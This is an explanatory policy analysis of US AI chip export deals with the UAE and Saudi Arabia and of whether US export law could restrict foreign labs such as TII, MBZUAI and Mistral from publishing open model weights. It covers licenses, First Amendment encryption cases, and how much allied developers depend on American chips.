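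The US and UAE governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 is building the campus, where the first big project, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI.

The number of chips is known only from press reports. The UAE may buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced processors a year, with 20 percent going to G42 and the rest to American companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. If all of them were B200s, with a TPP of about 36,000 each, G42's share alone would be equivalent to

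100,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 227,000 H100s a year.

That is more than four times what the AI Diffusion Rule's country cap would have allowed over three years.

Saudi Arabia made its deals through Humain, an AI company that its sovereign wealth fund launched that month. Humain first ordered 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. It planned to build up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems over five years, which TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* estimates would take several hundred thousand chips. AMD also agreed to supply chips. By November 2025 Humain was planning for 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025).

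### Licenses and deliveries

None of these announcements permitted a shipment. Exporters still needed licenses from BIS, and G42 waited six months for one.

| Date | Recipient | What the US government allowed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for its data centers in the UAE | Chips equal to 60,400 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100 |
| October 2025 | Other American companies in the UAE, including Oracle | Nvidia chips reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars |
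| November 19, 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or the equivalent |
| November 19, 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or the equivalent |
| July 10, 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, its cloud division Core42, and eight American companies | Advanced chips without a license |

The October licenses left out G42. Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, said that only data centers run by approved American operators would be eligible. A G42 spokesperson told Semafor that the company already had "gold-standard" security. Its data centers met the industry's standards, so it had few improvements left to offer.

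Six weeks later the government licensed G42 after all. A GB300 is at least as powerful as a B200, so the license covered at least

35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP,

or more than one and a half times the cap that the AI Diffusion Rule had set for a whole country through 2027. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) treats the approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy", in which the administration uses chip sales to cement alliances.

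The eight American companies in the July 2026 rule are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. BIS also said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The rule does not name the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) or the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), which publish most of the UAE's open models. Government agencies are exempt from the license requirement, but state-owned corporations and organizations that depend on government grants are not. It is hard to tell whether TII, a state research institute, or MBZUAI, a state-funded university, is exempt. Either institution could apply for approval, and the secretary of commerce would have to decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security advisor.

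The license figures are upper limits, and much less is known about deliveries. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE under licenses from the Biden administration. TelecomTV reported that Humain had Nvidia B300 systems running for government and business customers by early September 2026. AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia by the end of August, and The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reported that the companies still expected to reach up to one gigawatt by 2030.

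In October 2026, Humain expanded its Nvidia order to about 27,000 chips, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that about 6,000 were due by the end of the year and the other 21,000 from mid-2027. More than half of the expansion's power capacity is for an unnamed American customer. The whole order is less than 5 percent of the 600,000 chips Humain was planning for a year earlier.

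### What the buyers accepted

The US government has published only some of its terms for the chip deals. Others are known from company statements or from people who spoke to reporters. The licenses and bilateral agreements are not public.

The conditions mentioned most often concern security and diversion. The Commerce Department made the November 2025 licenses conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not describe them. The July 2026 rule is more specific. It allows license-free chips to go only to users on the approved list, who remain subject to BIS's rules on forbidden uses and users. Humain has publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, as G42 did before it. People familiar with the bilateral agreements told Bloomberg that the agreements contain terms against diverting technology to adversaries, but would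 not describe the security conditions on the licenses. Smith said only that Microsoft had to meet "very strict conditions" for its own licenses.

American companies also received a large role in owning and operating the hardware. At first this was known only from press reports, including one that put American operators' share of the UAE's chips at 80 percent. The July 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets G42 and Core42 keep their license-free status until April 6, 2027. To keep it longer, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS again.

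BIS did not define a US company. Export control specialists told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language and did not know how seriously to take it. G42 might qualify by incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American company, or perhaps placing its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. The option of becoming a US company appears only in BIS's introduction to the rule. The regulation itself contains only the expiry date, which applies unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Under that wording, G42 could reincorporate in Delaware and still lose its status if BIS did nothing.

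The third set of terms concerns investment in the United States. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years. Tom's Hardware reported that the two countries were expected to match each other's contributions dollar for dollar, and that future licenses would depend on the progress of the Emirati investments. Semafor reported that the October licenses followed an Emirati promise of reciprocal investment of unspecified size. G42 has said it will match what it builds in the UAE with construction in the United States. Saudi Arabia pledged $600 billion in May 2025 and raised this to almost $1 trillion in November. No published license makes the chips conditional on these sums, though BIS cited Emirati investment in the United States among its reasons for the July 2026 rule.

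G42 and Humain also have to report to the US government, but almost nothing is public about what they report. The Commerce Department did not say in its statement how often they must report or what they must include. The July 2026 rule sets no reporting schedule for G42's license-free purchases, but G42 may still owe reports on chips it bought under the earlier license.

None of the terms that have been published or reported in the press concerns the publication of model weights. The full texts are not public, so there could be an undisclosed term that does.

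### Criticism in Washington

Members of Congress and officials criticized the UAE agreement for not doing enough to keep chips from China. According to Tom's Hardware, they said it lacked precise safeguards to keep the chips in vetted data centers. Some thought the government had conceded too much by raising the yearly limit to 500,000 chips, up from 100,000 in an earlier proposal, without demanding stronger security in return. Bloomberg reported similar worries among Trump administration security officials, who feared that China's military could benefit from computing equipment or AI systems in the Gulf.

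Some Democrats objected to business links between the Trump family and MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. In 2025 MGX used a digital currency issued by the Trump family's company World Liberty Financial to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senators including Elizabeth Warren asked whether such business was influencing US policy. The White House denied any conflict of interest.

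Either criticism could delay chips for the Gulf or make them harder to get. But critics worried about smuggled servers will ask for better locks and more inspections, which do not affect which models TII publishes.

### What the Gulf published in the meantime

TII released its first large open model, Falcon 40B, in May 2023, and developers in both countries have kept publishing since. The table lists some of the main releases. The last column uses the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, so for K2-V2, which MBZUAI trained on about 12 trillion tokens, the result is

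6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.2 × 10^13 ≈ 5 × 10^24 operations.

| Model and developer | Release | Parameters | License | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (TII) | September 2023 | 180 billion | TII's own | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| K2-65B (MBZUAI and partners) | May 2024 | 65 billion | Apache 2.0 | 5 × 10^23 |
| ALLaM 7B (Saudi Data and AI Authority) | Early 2025 | 7 billion | Apache 2.0 | 2 × 10^23 |
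| Falcon-H1 (TII) | May 2025 | Up to 34 billion | TII's own | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| K2 Think (MBZUAI and G42) | September 2025 | 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | Built on a Chinese model |
| K2-V2 (MBZUAI) | December 2025 | 70 billion | Apache 2.0 | 5 × 10^24 |

Apache 2.0 is a standard software license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including for profit. TII's licenses are a little stricter. They forbid certain harmful uses, and a company needs TII's permission to sell access to Falcon 180B as a hosted service.

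All the hardware that the developers have identified is American, but they did not always have to import it. TII trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon. G42 and MBZUAI trained Jais, an Arabic and English model released in August 2023, on a supercomputer in California built by the American chip company Cerebras. Refusing to ship chips to Abu Dhabi would not have stopped either project, though the US government might have found other ways to interfere.

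After G42 promised to give up Chinese equipment, it and MBZUAI still used a Chinese model to make K2 Think. They further trained Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba that anyone could download, and offered the result to users on Cerebras chips. No known term of G42's deals forbade using a Chinese model. In January 2026 MBZUAI released a second version of K2 Think, built on its own K2-V2.

Saudi Arabia's record is more mixed. Humain took over the ALLaM project and in August 2025 launched a chat app based on a larger, 34-billion-parameter version, whose weights it did not publish. Nothing connects this decision to the chip negotiations, and a company that wants people to use its app has an ordinary commercial reason to keep its best model private.

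TII released Falcon-H1 less than a week after Trump left Abu Dhabi. G42 helped launch K2 Think in September 2025, while it was pleading with US officials for chips and an objection from the Commerce Department would have had the most influence. G42 got its license ten weeks later, and MBZUAI published K2-V2 the following month. Any dislike US officials had for these releases did not hold up the chips, and G42 went ahead despite any concern about how they would react.

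The Gulf's past releases are a poor guide to whether Washington would tolerate future ones. Training each model in the table took at most about one-twentieth of the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled closed weights, and people could already download comparable models from American or Chinese companies. But at 40 percent of peak speed, 35,000 of the new Blackwell chips could repeat the K2-V2 training run in about two days and complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

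### Approved buyers since November 2026

The November 2026 rule exempts preapproved buyers in the UAE, as Holland & Knight notes, so G42, Core42, the government agencies and the eight American companies can still receive chips without a license.

Their approval never exempted them from the part of the EAR that deals with forbidden uses and users. That limit matters more now than it did in July, because BIS put its new data center control in that part. If G42 gives Chinese companies more computing power than the control allows, its suppliers will need a license after all, so they have to ask about G42's customers before they ship.

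No such list exists for Humain. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS restored the older license requirements for the country groups that include Saudi Arabia, so Humain needs licenses as before. Its plans also depend on outside tenants. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at a Saudi campus, to be phased in from late 2027. Nebius would presumably rent that capacity to its own customers, and Humain's suppliers would have to learn enough about those customers to satisfy BIS.

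Approvals for the region have grown larger. Wilkins reports in *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* that the US government approved 300,000 chips for Qatar on November 23, 2026. Up to 200,000 are for data centers owned by American companies, and the rest are for QAI, Qatar's state-owned AI company. QAI could receive a third of the chips, a larger share than the fifth that G42 was reportedly promised.

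### Strong leverage or cheap demands?

The Gulf states made large concessions to Washington in exchange for chips, and they kept publishing models. Someone who believes in chip leverage can argue that it worked and that Washington used it for other things. G42 gave up suppliers it had relied on and accepted an American executive on its board, and American companies received chips in the UAE before it did. Since Washington obtained all this, it could probably also have obtained a safety test for the most powerful open models if it had asked.

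A skeptic would reply that these demands were easy to meet. The UAE has more capital than it can invest at home, and American AI companies were already attractive investments. G42 gave up Huawei as a supplier to get better chips from Nvidia. American operators brought customers such as OpenAI, whose business helps to pay for the campus. On this account, the Gulf states gave Washington things they valued less than chips, and their compliance is no evidence of how they would respond to a demand that harmed their interests.

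The demand that G42 become a US company could hurt both G42 and the UAE. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments in the Middle East and Africa, promising that they will keep legal and political control of their data. American courts can order an American company to hand over data it holds anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that an American G42 "would fatally compromise the core pitch" of that product. The UAE would also lose its best proof that a country outside the United States and China can have a leading AI company of its own.

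The UAE has some means of resisting the US demand that G42 become American in substance before April 2027. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake both own part of G42 and have influence in Washington, and Emirati funds are large investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If G42 nevertheless meets the demand in time, the skeptic's account will look much weaker. If BIS quietly renews G42's approval while the company is still Emirati, that will suggest either that the demand was never serious or that the UAE could refuse it. EnterpriseAM also suggests that Washington may want the deadline mainly as leverage in other parts of the relationship, or may want its own stake in G42, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel.

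How much the Gulf states would lose from a release limit depended on how Washington wrote it. TII and MBZUAI publish largely for reputation, and MBZUAI deliberately releases its training data and code along with its weights. A general ban would destroy much of the value of that work. A required test for models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have applied to none of the releases in the table, so the two countries could have accepted it in 2025 and given up almost nothing at first. Under both accounts of the leverage, they would therefore probably have agreed to the testing requirement. The accounts differ on whether the Gulf states would have kept the promise once they had a model above the threshold and wanted to publish it.

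The first account fits the record somewhat better, because G42's break with its Chinese partners was more than a token concession and came before the US government had promised G42 large numbers of chips. But the record is weak evidence of how the Gulf would have answered a demand that Washington never made. If G42 applies to renew its approval, BIS will have a chance to make that demand, since it judges such applications case by case on broad national security and foreign policy grounds.

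## Whether US law could limit the publication of a foreign model

None of the publicly known terms of the Gulf chip deals restricts publication. If BIS wanted to restrict it, it could try to control a foreign model's weights directly, make limits on release a condition of a chip license, or treat publication as a forbidden use of chips the model's developer already has.

### Why published weights are outside the export rules

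With few exceptions, BIS can require a license only for items that are subject to the EAR. Section 734.3 excludes published technology and software. Under section 734.7, material counts as published if someone places it in a public library, hands it out at an open conference or posts it on a website that anyone can visit, as long as people are free to pass it on.

Open-weight developers depend heavily on this exclusion. BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Without the exclusion, a laboratory that posted controlled weights online would be exporting them to every country, including China.

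The exclusion is part of BIS's own regulations, so BIS can narrow it, as the Commerce Department did for encryption. When the department took over most encryption controls from the State Department in 1996, it continued to require an export license for encryption software even after the software was published. It exempted printed books, so an author could mail printed code abroad without a license but needed one to post the same code online. From 2000, developers could post encryption source code without a license if they sent the government the web address. Since 2021, BIS has required that notice only for unusual kinds of cryptography.

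BIS made another exception in 2020, for files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. Those files remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. Weights resemble these files in that a computer can use them without anyone reading them. BIS could write a similar exception for the weights of very large models, or it could copy the milder encryption rule and require only notice.

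### The encryption cases

If BIS required a license to publish weights, American developers would probably challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The closest precedents are two cases about encryption.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The government told him he needed a license, and he sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him 2–1. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It found that the license requirement was a prior restraint, a system that lets officials block speech in advance. It held the restraint unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and applicants could not ask a court to review a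 refusal.

The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules a few months later and the rehearing never took place, so the opinion does not bind any court.

Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law, but US export rules required a license. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that code also makes computers do things, and that the government may regulate this function. A restriction would have to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and go no further than that interest requires. The government had changed its rules, so the judges sent the case back to the lower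 court without deciding whether the license requirement met this test.

In both cases, the judges relied on the fact that people read source code. Weights are a harder case because nobody reads billions of parameters to learn what a developer thinks. But researchers do study published weights to learn how models work, and BIS cited such research as a reason for its 2025 exemption. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections even so.

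Under the Bernstein panel's standards, those protections would include clear criteria, a deadline and access to a court. Court access would be the hardest to provide under current law, because Congress exempted BIS's export control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that BIS exceeded its powers.

### Could a French laboratory claim free speech?

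A French laboratory has a much weaker First Amendment claim than an American one. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Congress had required groups receiving US money for HIV work to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down that condition for American groups in 2013, but in 2020 it let the government impose it on their foreign affiliates.

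Americans connected with the release could sue instead. An American co-author could claim a right to publish, and so could Hugging Face, an American company, if its website hosted the model. American users might cite *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court protected people's right to receive foreign political mail. But courts often defer to the government on national security. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent sold it, despite free speech claims from the company and its American users.

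### Reviving the control on foreign-trained weights

The AI Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights stayed in the regulations until November 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* pointed out that summer that BIS could start enforcing it without a new rule. Now BIS would have to write the control again, including the foreign direct product rule for models trained abroad. It could put the new version into effect before inviting comments, as it did with both the 2025 rule and its replacement.

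To cover open models, BIS would have to leave out the old exemption and also amend section 734.7, which would otherwise still exclude the weights from export controls once the laboratory had posted them. A French laboratory would then need a license to post a large model it had trained on US-controlled chips. If it posted the model without one, General Prohibition 10, which BIS invoked against Huawei's chips, could make it illegal for companies that knew of the violation to use the model.

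Jurisdiction is the weakest part of this approach. BIS treated a data center as a plant and model weights as its product, but never enforced that theory, so no court reviewed it.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by letter in June 2026, lawyers at Mayer Brown noted in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had not identified any controlled item for which the models were necessary. BIS would face the same problem with the weights of a general-purpose French model. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, so BIS would have to persuade judges that the Act covers such weights.

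A limit on publication would also be hard to enforce. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says open models were exempted because they cannot be contained after publication. BIS would have to stop a release beforehand or deter it with the threat of punishment, and a French laboratory with few American assets would mainly fear losing access to its next chips.

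### A release limit in a chip license

BIS could use that fear more directly by making limits on model release a condition of a chip license. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate because they are already subject to the EAR, so BIS would not have to claim jurisdiction over the model.

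The 2018 Act leaves license terms largely to the Commerce Department and sets broad purposes for export controls, including protecting national security, furthering foreign policy, and keeping items from being used in terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. A requirement to test, before publication, whether a powerful model could help someone develop biological weapons would fit these purposes well, but a ban on publishing any model would be harder to justify.

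BIS could word the condition as a limit on how the buyer uses the chips. For example, the buyer might promise not to train a model on them with more than 10^26 operations unless independent testers examine the model before publication. Export licenses commonly include such limits on use. A condition on everything the laboratory publishes, including models trained on older or rented chips, would be less closely connected to the export.

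BIS's January 2026 policy on selling H200-class chips to China requires cloud companies that receive the chips to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them, according to National Law Review. This is the nearest known precedent for using chip licenses to limit a model's release, but it is imperfect because a cloud company that promises not to transfer weights gives up much less than a developer that promises not to publish its own model.

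A laboratory could object that BIS may not use a license to restrict published information that its own regulations exclude. BIS would answer that it was enforcing a promise about chips. No court has decided this question. The Supreme Court's 2020 decision on foreign aid helps BIS because it allowed a condition on foreign organizations that the government could not impose on American ones. The comparison is not exact, however, because the government was giving away its own money in that case, while here it would be permitting Nvidia to sell chips.

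### How long a condition lasts and what a breach costs

A license usually gives the exporter four years to ship, but BIS can set conditions on use that last longer. The exporter, which normally holds the license, must tell the buyer in writing about any conditions that apply to the buyer, and BIS can require a signed acknowledgment. A buyer that then breaks a condition is itself violating the EAR. BIS would have to draft any limit on releasing models carefully, because a laboratory can publish a model years after scrapping the chips that trained it.

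For each violation, BIS can impose a civil fine of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. If the license covered 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, the maximum would be

2 × 10,000 × $30,000 = $600 million.

A willful violation is also a crime. BIS could have trouble collecting a fine from a company in Abu Dhabi, but it could issue a denial order, which bars the company from receiving any item subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying one to the company.

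A BIS denial order can seriously harm a foreign company. In 2017 the Chinese telecom company ZTE admitted shipping American equipment to Iran, and BIS imposed a seven-year denial order but suspended it on the condition that ZTE kept to a settlement. BIS activated the order in April 2018 because ZTE had made false statements about disciplining the employees involved. ZTE halted its main operations within a month. BIS lifted the order only after ZTE paid another $1 billion, placed $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

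A committee of several departments can add a foreign company to the Entity List without proving a breach, if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee could try to apply this standard to a laboratory in Paris that had published a dangerous model, even if the laboratory had never accepted a release limit. If it listed the laboratory, exporters would need licenses to supply it, and BIS could attach conditions to those licenses.

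Chip exports to France and South Korea need no license, so BIS could not impose a license condition on them without a listing or some other new license requirement. Exports to Saudi Arabia do need a license, and although A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists a presumption of approval for the country groups that include Saudi Arabia, that presumption does not prevent BIS from attaching conditions. In the UAE, approved buyers such as G42 currently need no license, so BIS would have to put a release limit into the terms of their approval.

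### Publication as a use of chips

The November 2026 rule also restricts how data centers abroad use chips after delivery, because BIS treats a new use as a new transfer. The restriction covers computing provided "to or for" companies from Macau or D:5 countries, and BIS interpreted "for" broadly.

According to Holland & Knight, BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that the control extends to a data center whose customer is based elsewhere but is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". Suppose a French laboratory rents 5,000 H100s in France (about 79 million TPP, far above the rule's threshold of 12 million). It trains a model and posts the weights, and engineers at Alibaba download them. This raises the question of whether the laboratory has provided a model to a Chinese company.

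Anyone who posts a strong model can be nearly certain that Chinese companies will download it. Read literally, the EAR may count that as "knowledge", which includes awareness of a high probability, as National Law Review (2026) notes in an article on the rule. The cloud company could then need a license to keep renting out its chips, and its suppliers could need one to ship it more.

There are good reasons to reject this reading. "For an entity" ordinarily means on that entity's behalf, and a laboratory that publishes to the whole world is not working for Alibaba. BIS also repealed its control on closed weights in the same rule, and it would be odd for BIS to replace that control with a stricter one on open weights through a single phrase in an introduction. The reading would also treat similar projects differently in a strange way. Because the rule does not cover data centers inside the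 United States, Meta could train an open model in Texas without difficulty, while a French laboratory doing the same in France would put its cloud company at risk.

Whether US law could limit publication probably depends on how directly the laboratory deals with the Chinese company. The table applies to a laboratory that rents more than 12 million TPP in a data center outside the United States.

| What the laboratory does | Does BIS's wording cover it? |
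|---|---|
| Trains a model on commission for a Chinese company | Yes |
| Sells a Chinese company a private copy of its model | Yes, on its face |
| Publishes a model and separately gives a Chinese cloud company permission to sell access to it | Arguably |
| Publishes a model that Chinese companies download without contacting it | Probably not, but untested |

The third row could affect the Technology Innovation Institute, whose license for Falcon 180B requires companies to get permission before selling access to the model. If the institute trained a successor in a rented data center and gave a Chinese cloud company permission to sell access to it, the institute and the company would have a direct business relationship.

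Law firms describe the wording slightly differently. WilmerHale refers to a customer that may be training or providing models to an entity in a D:5 country. A&O Shearman refers to one that "trains or supplies models for an end user" there, a description that fits an anonymous download less well. Holland & Knight concludes that companies must investigate their customers more closely. None of the three discusses open downloads in explaining this wording, and no court has interpreted it.

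An older control, from October 2023, also contains the words "for an entity". BIS now maintains that this control has always covered chips in a data center where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. That test could hardly apply to published weights, because someone who downloads a model runs it on other hardware.

The way BIS announced this interpretation is still a reason for caution. Before the November rule, many companies believed they could lawfully rent chips to Chinese customers abroad, and BIS now advises those in violation to report themselves. National Law Review describes BIS's position as retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions about past deployments "contestable". A court might agree, since the Supreme Court held in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own rule if it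 would cause unfair surprise. But a cloud company would rather avoid the dispute, even if it could win.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS may also lack the power to control remote computing at all. It first advised in 2009 that computing services fall outside the EAR, and it issued similar opinions in 2011 and 2014. All three were still on its website in mid-2026, according to Mondaq, and industry relied on them widely.

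The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. It had not become law when BIS issued the November rule, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Critics of the rule can argue that BIS would not have lobbied for the bill if it already had the power.

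BIS can reply that it regulates the chips rather than the service. If a buyer plans to use an item for missiles or chemical weapons, BIS has long required a license even for exports it would otherwise allow. A license requirement for chips going to a data center with large Chinese customers is similar, and this part of the rule looks fairly secure.

BIS has a weaker legal case for controlling chips that have already arrived. Its regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in how someone uses an item, but an operator might accept a new customer without moving or altering anything. WilmerHale also points out that when BIS demanded licenses from data centers already serving Chinese companies, it did not identify which prohibition those licenses would lift. But BIS could largely impose the future export restrictions it announced as a penalty without settling whether it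 has authority over chips already abroad.

A lawsuit over the June 2026 letter to Anthropic might clarify BIS's powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the letter, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, the model Legion had been using, on July 1, so the court may find the case moot.

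Whether BIS wins or loses on remote access, it would keep its full power to put conditions on new chip shipments, and section 734.7 would still exclude published weights from the EAR.

### Which approach has the strongest legal basis

A license condition has the strongest legal basis, because BIS clearly controls the chips and a foreign buyer has few rights in American courts. The safest condition would require a test only for very capable models trained on the licensed chips. BIS could try this now with Humain or a Singaporean laboratory, but with Mistral or LG it would first have to create and justify a license requirement.

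The second option is a new control on weights, which BIS could apply to laboratories in every country. Its rules on encryption and on computer files for making guns are precedents for controlling material that people have already posted online. But BIS would have to defend an untested claim of jurisdiction over models trained abroad. If the control also covered American developers, they would have a serious free speech case. BIS could avoid that challenge by controlling only foreign models, but it would then have to explain why a French model needed a license when an equally capable American one did not.

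The restriction on data centers is the weakest basis for stopping a release, although it is already in force. To use it, BIS would have to read one phrase in the restriction's introduction broadly enough to cover anonymous downloads, and BIS's authority over installed chips is also in doubt. The restriction could still discourage a release even if BIS never made that argument. A cloud company worried about its own chip supply might ask a laboratory not to publish, and the laboratory would have no government decision to challenge.

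## How much chip dependence would bind allied developers

An export license condition or a cautious cloud company can hold back a model only if its developer needs more chips or rented computing power. Nearly every allied laboratory trains on American-designed chips. Some already own enough to train another model, while others rent them and could lose access quickly.

### The chips allied laboratories train on

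Mistral has gone furthest toward owning its hardware. It trained its newest model, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centers, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. If each has the computing power of a B200, together they equal

3,800 × 36,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 8,600 H100s.

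Mistral has more chips on the way. IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3*, a secondary account, reports that the company borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 GB300s near Paris, and made a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* gives a figure of 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips for a site in Essonne, just south of Paris, so the two figures may count some of the same chips. It is unclear how many have arrived. Mistral wants 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026). At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would power about 500,000 chips, nearly all of which Mistral would still have to import.

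South Korean laboratories have modest clusters but have ordered many more chips. SK Telecom runs a cluster of about 1,000 B200s in Seoul. Upstage trained its Solar Open model on B200s with help from a government program that rents chips for national AI projects. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply about 260,000 chips to South Korea over several years, including about 50,000 for the government, 60,000 for Naver and 50,000 for SK Group.

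Cohere mostly rents its computing power. It trained Command A, a 111-billion-parameter model, on H100s. In December 2024, the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million for computing at a new Canadian data center run by CoreWeave, an American cloud company.

The Swiss institutes behind Apertus used Alps, a public supercomputer with about 10,750 Nvidia GH200s, each roughly as fast as an H100 for training.

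| Developer | Chips for training | Owner and location | Further supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3,800 Grace Blackwells | Mistral, in Europe | 13,800 GB300s near Paris; sites in Sweden |
| SK Telecom | About 1,000 B200s | SK Telecom, in Seoul | About 50,000 chips planned for SK Group |
| Upstage | B200s | Rented, in South Korea | Possible share of the government's 50,000 |
| Cohere | H100s | Mostly rented | CoreWeave data center in Canada |
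| Apertus | Up to 4,096 GH200s | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, in Lugano | No large order known |

Washington would have more leverage over these developers through the chips they are still waiting for than through the ones they already have. If it blocked those exports, SK Group could lose a project many times the size of SK Telecom's present cluster, and Mistral would still owe its lenders money for chips it could not get.

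### Mistral Large 4 and its release

Mistral Large 4 is the strongest recent model from an allied laboratory, so it is a good test of how much hardware a release requires. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small part of the network chooses which other parts process each token. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time according to Mistral's announcement, or 52 billion according to later reports.

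Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on its own servers on October 6, 2026, with the weights due on October 27 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). The weights were on Hugging Face by October 29 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). A compressed version runs on four B200 chips. Anyone can download, modify and host the model, but a company needs a commercial license to sell access to it.

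Mistral used the three weeks between preview and publication partly for safety checks. It monitored the preview and automatically blocked malicious requests, while cybersecurity companies and state authorities tested the model's hacking abilities through a private connection, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Mistral chose the testers and could decide what to do with the results. Still, it has already accepted a delay and outside testing without pressure from anyone, so a release limit that required about the same would add little burden.

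A ban on publishing weights would hurt Mistral much more. Pierre Stock, its vice president for science, told Journal du Net that open weights guarantee nobody can cut off access to the model, because copies will be all over the internet. Mistral sells this assurance to governments and companies that fear losing access to American closed models. If it stopped publishing weights to keep its chip supply, it would lose much of what distinguishes it from the developers of those models.

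### How much computing a release takes

Mistral Large 4's training compute depends on its active parameters. With 49 billion of them and an assumed 30 trillion tokens of training text, the usual estimate gives

6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 9 × 10^24 operations,

or about a tenth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for closed weights. The token count is the weakest part of this estimate. It lies between the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3 and the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for Qwen3. Halving or doubling it would halve or double the result.

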